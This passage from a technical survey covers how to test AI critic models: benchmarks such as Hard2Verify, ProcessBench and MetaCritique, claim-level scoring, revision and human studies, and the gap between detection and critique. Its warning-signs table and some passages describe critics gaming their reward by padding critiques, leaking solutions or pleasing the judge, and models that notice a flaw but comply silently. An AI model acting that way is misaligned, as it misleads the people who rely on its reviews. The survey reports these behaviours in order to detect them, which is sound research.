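A model is shown both designs, once in each order, and has to choose the sounder one. It gets credit only if it chooses the original both times, so random guessing scores 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 43%. The researchers had removed many easy items. Their human reviewers judged about 86% of the items valid, so some answers marked wrong may not be mistakes.

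When models chose the flawed design, they sometimes praised it for being more specific, more transparent or closer to common practice. One model preferred a design that disclosed a small leak of supervision data over one that didn't specify the procedure. A judge with this habit would give higher rewards to critiques that praise designs for looking rigorous.

*Tampered ML* provides a test but does not train a critic. ReviewRL, ActReview, ProReviewer and InternReviewer were trained on papers from general machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and the idea-level critics were trained on engineering tasks. None was trained specifically on alignment research, and it is unclear whether any critic has been. The paired designs could provide a reward for training one, since the sounder design in each pair is known in advance. However, they would not cover questions that published machine-learning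 experiments rarely raise, such as whether a model trained to deceive is a good stand-in for one that learned to deceive by itself.

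## Testing a trained critic

Training raises whatever the reward measures, so a rising reward is weak evidence that a critic has improved. Researchers need to test it on answers to questions it has never seen, and measure abilities that the reward did not cover. The order below starts with the cheapest measurements:

1. *Verdicts.* Measure accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers separately.
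2. *Truth of the reported flaws.* Split each critique into single claims and check each one.
3. *Recall.* Count how many known flaws the critic reports, both natural and planted.
4. *Revision.* Let a generator revise all the answers, including the right ones, and calculate the correction and damage rates.
5. *People.* Give the critiques to people who have to judge the answers, and compare them with people working alone.

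A critic can do well at one step and fail at a later one. For example, fine-tuning made RefCritic's verdicts much more accurate but hardly improved revisions.

### Verdicts

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked critics to find the first wrong step in 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, or to state that there was none. The solutions came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and experts spent over 500 hours marking their 1,860 steps. One critic, Llama-3.3-70B, averaged 49.4% accuracy across sound and flawed solutions, which corresponds to accepting 41 of the 42 sound solutions but locating the error in only 2 of the 158 flawed ones. The average obscures how rarely it found errors. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two accuracies (also used for DeepCritic), was 2.5. GPT-5's F1 score was 69.7, which corresponds to accepting 33 of the sound solutions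 and locating the error in 99 of the flawed ones.

The other weak critics failed in the same way. Weaker critics accepted a larger share of the correct steps, approaching 100%, but detected a smaller share of the wrong ones, approaching zero.

The labels need checking too. *ProcessBench* (2024) is a set of 3,400 maths solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. Among solutions with a right final answer, 3.5% contained an error on school-level problems and 51.8% did on the hardest set. If the labels come from final answers alone, a test on hard problems will count many valid objections as false alarms.

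Labels for individual steps depend on how strict the annotators were. The critic in *LeanPRM* (2026) learned to reject the first step that lacks a justification, but *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. Over three checkpoints, the number of solutions in which the critic objected before the step marked in *ProcessBench* rose from 158 to 379. *LeanPRM* suggests that the difference in strictness explains most of the critic's shortfall on *ProcessBench*, but nobody has checked the early objections. Reading a few dozen of them would show whether the critic is wrong or is applying a stricter standard than the annotators did.

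### Scoring single claims

A critique usually mixes true and false statements, so one grade for the whole text hides a lot. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, introduced MetaCritique, which scores each statement separately:

1. GPT-4 writes a reference answer to the question and a reference critique of the answer under review.
2. GPT-4 splits both critiques into the smallest statements that make sense on their own.
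3. It checks whether each statement in the critic's text is true. The share of true statements is the precision.
4. It checks whether the critic's text covers each statement in the reference critique. The share covered is the recall.

Critique A of the file function contains four such statements. (Sun and colleagues left out code generation because finding errors in code takes special tools, but the arithmetic is the same.)

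| Statement in critique A | True? |
|---|---|
| The check accepts /safedir_backup/keys.txt | yes |
| That file is outside /safedir | yes |
| The code should use `commonpath()` | yes |
| A path with ".." escapes /safedir | no |

| Statement in the reference critique | Covered by A? |
|---|---|
| The check accepts directories such as /safedir_backup | yes |
| A symbolic link can lead outside /safedir | no |
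| The code should compare whole directory names | yes |
| The code should resolve links with `realpath()` | no |

Precision is 3/4, recall is 2/4, and their F1 score is 0.60. Critique A's precision was 50% in an earlier count that included only the two flaws it reported. MetaCritique also counts true statements that report no flaw, so a critic can raise its precision by describing the answer accurately or adding nitpicks.

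Sun and colleagues tested MetaCritique on 300 critiques of 100 flawed answers. GPT-4 judged single statements about as accurately as a person did (85–89% against 85–90%). For model-written critiques, MetaCritique's F1 scores correlated at 0.89 with scores based on human judgements, compared with 0.39 when GPT-4 rated each critique from 1 to 7. But the human judges worked from GPT-4's reference critiques and lists of statements, so the correlation doesn't show whether those references and lists were complete.

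The choice of reference also affects the ranking of critics. Auto-J had the highest recall (70.7%), while people had one of the lowest (60.7%) but the highest precision (83.2%). The human critiques averaged 3.3 statements, compared with 8.1 for the model-written ones. Auto-J was also trained on GPT-4's critiques, which probably helped it match a reference by GPT-4. Sun and colleagues advise against measuring recall on creative tasks, where no reference could list every good suggestion.

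*EnGRICH* uses human feedback as the reference and pairs each of the critic's claims with at most one reference claim. If $M$ claims match, out of $a$ in the critique and $h$ in the reference, then

$$F_1=\frac{2M}{a+h}$$

Two of critique A's statements match, so its score is 4/8, or 0.50. Repeating a point no longer helps, because only one copy can match. But a true claim that the human reviewer did not make now lowers the score. MetaCritique is therefore better for finding invented flaws, and *EnGRICH*'s measure is better for comparing critics with careful reviewers.

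### Known flaws and unfamiliar generators

Researchers should report recall on planted and natural flaws separately, as McAleese and colleagues did for CriticGPT, because an average could hide that a critic finds only the kind of flaw that contractors plant.

Recall also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each reviewed solutions by all three. Claude's errors were the easiest for all three to detect, while GPT-5 and Gemini both missed the most errors in Gemini's solutions. Gemini was also more lenient with its own solutions than with GPT-5's, accepting 92.9% of the correct steps versus 85.1%. A test that uses answers from only one model can't separate the critic's skill from how hard that model's mistakes are to detect.

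Saunders and colleagues saw the same effect with models of different sizes. The share of summaries in which labelers found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest model to over 30% for the strongest. Among the flawed summaries, those by stronger models were also harder to critique. A critic's recall on a weak generator's answers will therefore probably be higher than its recall on a strong generator's answers.

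### Isolating one ability

Accuracy after revision depends on the critic's judgement, its advice and the generator. Researchers can test the advice separately from the judgement by telling the generator which answers are wrong, as Xi and colleagues did with an oracle. On MATH, this raised accuracy with Critique-RL's 7B critic by almost 5 points, the amount by which the critic's mistaken verdicts had lowered it.

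Researchers can test a critic's judgement separately from its advice by using only its verdicts to filter answers. In *RefCritic*, Tang and colleagues had the generator answer each question many times, removed the answers the critic rejected, and took the most common of the rest. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, filtering 16 answers raised the vote's accuracy from 61.6% to 65.1%. Revision with the same critic raised single-answer accuracy only from 58.7% to 59.3%. The critic was trained on maths, and its judgement seems to have transferred to science better than its advice did.

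*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tests how well a model finds the first error in a physics solution under three conditions: working alone, working with the correct final answer, and judging one step at a time without seeing the later ones. A critic that does much better with the correct answer is probably weak mainly at solving the problem, while one that does about the same needs practice in locating errors.

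### Would the generator have improved anyway?

The test needs two sets of control revisions, one written without any feedback and one written after a fixed sentence like the one in RL4F's comparison. Critiques also use computation that could have produced more answers. One round produces three texts (an answer, a critique and a revision), so Xi and colleagues compared $K$ rounds with $3K$ independent answers, choosing the most common final answer in both cases. On MATH and GSM8K, the rounds with Critique-RL gave better results for the same number of texts.

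Comparing methods by the number of texts they generate favours critics that write at length. If an answer takes 700 tokens and a critique 3,500, one round of answer, critique and revised answer uses 4,900 tokens. That is enough for seven answers, but a comparison by number of texts allows only three. Comparing the number of tokens would be fairer, and if a critic serves only a few questions, the comparison should also include the compute used to train it.

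Small tests of a critic can mislead. If revision breaks 10 of 100 right answers, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 6% to 17%. If the generator is usually right, a rate near 17% could lower overall accuracy even if the critic fixes most of the wrong answers.

### Testing with people

Saunders and colleagues assigned six labelers to each question, two for each of three kinds of summary, one with the critic's help and one without. None had read the passage before, so nobody could recall a flaw from an earlier round. The labelers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied, so an experiment like this needs an independent check of the reported flaws, such as the one that the writers of the misleading summaries did.

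The most useful measure is whether people reach the right decision with the critic's help, such as choosing the program that works. Raters' preferences, used to evaluate CriticGPT, and acceptance rates, used for OpenAI's Codex reviewer, don't measure this directly.

### Generating, detecting and putting into words

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without writing down what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap by having the model write two answers to a question and choosing one of them in three ways:

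- *Generation.* Choose at random.
- *Detection.* Choose the answer that the model considers less likely to contain a flaw.
- *Critique.* Have the model critique both answers, let a person judge how serious the valid criticisms are, and choose the answer with the less serious flaw.

The better the chosen answers, the stronger the ability. Suppose 60% of answers are right. Both answers in a pair are then right 36% of the time, and exactly one is right 48% of the time. If detection picks the right answer in 80% of these mixed pairs and critique does so in 65%, the results are:

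| Method | Chosen answers that are right |
|---|---|
| Generation | 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.50 = 60.0% |
| Detection | 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.80 = 74.4% |
| Critique | 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.65 = 67.2% |

The gap between detection and critique is 7.2 points, so the critiques produce only half of the improvement possible with the model's own judgement. Both answers are to the same question, so the model can't score higher by guessing which questions are hard.

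For summaries, Saunders and colleagues found that detection was ahead of critique by a gap of about the same size in small and large models. Detection was also ahead on logic puzzles (3-SAT), but critique did better on addition and multiple-choice reading questions. Critique can come out ahead because a person discards the invalid criticisms, so the model can include low-confidence ones. The comparison can also unfairly favour detection, since a model may mark a summary down because it recognises the style of a labeler who often writes poor ones, without identifying any flaw. A positive gap therefore doesn't prove that the model's critiques leave out flaws it can identify.

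These models had learned only by imitation, and Saunders and colleagues did not know whether reinforcement learning would change the results. Pandit and colleagues later found that the share of their own steps that GPT-5, Gemini and Claude judged correctly was usually larger than the share they had got right. Approving every step would make the two shares equal, so the difference comes from errors that the models caught on a second look. The gap between detecting and writing also persists in some trained critics, such as ProReviewer.

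Other recent tests measure whether models object to a flaw without being asked for a critique. In *RPCBench* (2026), which puts false premises into requests for recommendations, GPT-5.5 and six other recent models objected 54–60% of the time. When they objected, they scored at least 0.88 out of 1 for locating the problem. In *MMPCBench* (2026), which includes images, a group of mostly older models detected 33.2% of the errors on average and usually carried out the flawed request. A model that stays silent may have missed the flaw or noticed it and complied anyway, so these rates do not measure the gap itself.

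### Benchmarks in use in 2026

| Benchmark | Ability it measures | What the critic's output is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| *ProcessBench* | finding the first wrong step | human labels |
| *Hard2Verify* | judging every step of difficult solutions | expert labels |
| *AdvancedMathBench* | rejecting proofs for valid reasons | experts' notes on each error |

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) still uses both *ProcessBench* and *Hard2Verify*. On *ProcessBench*, the stronger of RefCritic's two critics scored 77.1 in 2025, and Fan and colleagues' critic, with only 4 billion parameters, scored 85.2 in 2026. *Hard2Verify* is harder, which leaves more room to tell strong critics apart. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scores steps without writing critiques, fell from 78.3 on *ProcessBench* to 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. GPT-5 scored 69.7 on *Hard2Verify* in October 2025, and newer models may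 score much higher.

Scores on *Hard2Verify* also depend on the instructions and the amount of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5 when Pandit and colleagues asked it directly for the first error, and 62.8 when it had to label every step. For Seed-OSS-36B, the same change lowered the score from 45.2 to 33.6. More reasoning raised gpt-oss-120B's score for labelling steps from 61.5 to 74.6, so researchers should report the reasoning setting along with the score. Combining up to 16 brief reviews from gpt-oss-20B by vote brought no real gain.

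*AdvancedMathBench* covers more of the test procedure than the other two. Kong and colleagues instruct the grader to check whether the verdict is right, whether the critic found the first fatal error and all the smaller ones, and whether it objected to any sound step.

Other benchmarks test written critiques more broadly. *CriticEval* covers nine kinds of task and has GPT-4 grade critiques by comparing them with annotated reference critiques. *RealCritic* (2025) scores a critique by whether it leads to a correct solution. People who read a sample of the critiques found that 26% had the right verdict but were of low quality, which a test of verdicts alone would miss.

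For code, *SWR-Bench* uses 1,000 manually verified pull requests and checks how many of the known issues a review covers. Its automatic grading agrees with people about 90% of the time. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also tests reviews with the context of the whole repository, because earlier benchmarks had split code review into isolated tasks.

### Warning signs

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
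|---|---|---|
| The critic gives nearly every answer the same verdict | mostly right or mostly wrong answers in training, or problems too hard for the critic | pair right and wrong answers to the same question; add easier problems |
| Critiques get longer but report no more real flaws | a reward for the number of points, or a judge that prefers long text | check each claim; subtract reward for false ones; limit the length |
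| The critic writes out solutions instead of critiques | a revision reward that pays for any correct revision | penalise leaked solutions; test on problems that the critic can't solve |
| Verdicts are right but the reasons are wrong | a verdict reward that ignores the rest of the critique | reward the critic only if a meta-verifier or known flaws confirm its reasons |
| Revisions improve just as much without the critique | the generator corrects its own mistakes on a second attempt | reward the improvement over revisions written without a critique |
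| Results collapse with another generator | training on one model's errors | train on answers from several models |
| The judge's scores rise but people see no improvement | the critic has learned what the judge likes | use a different judge for testing; have people compare a sample |
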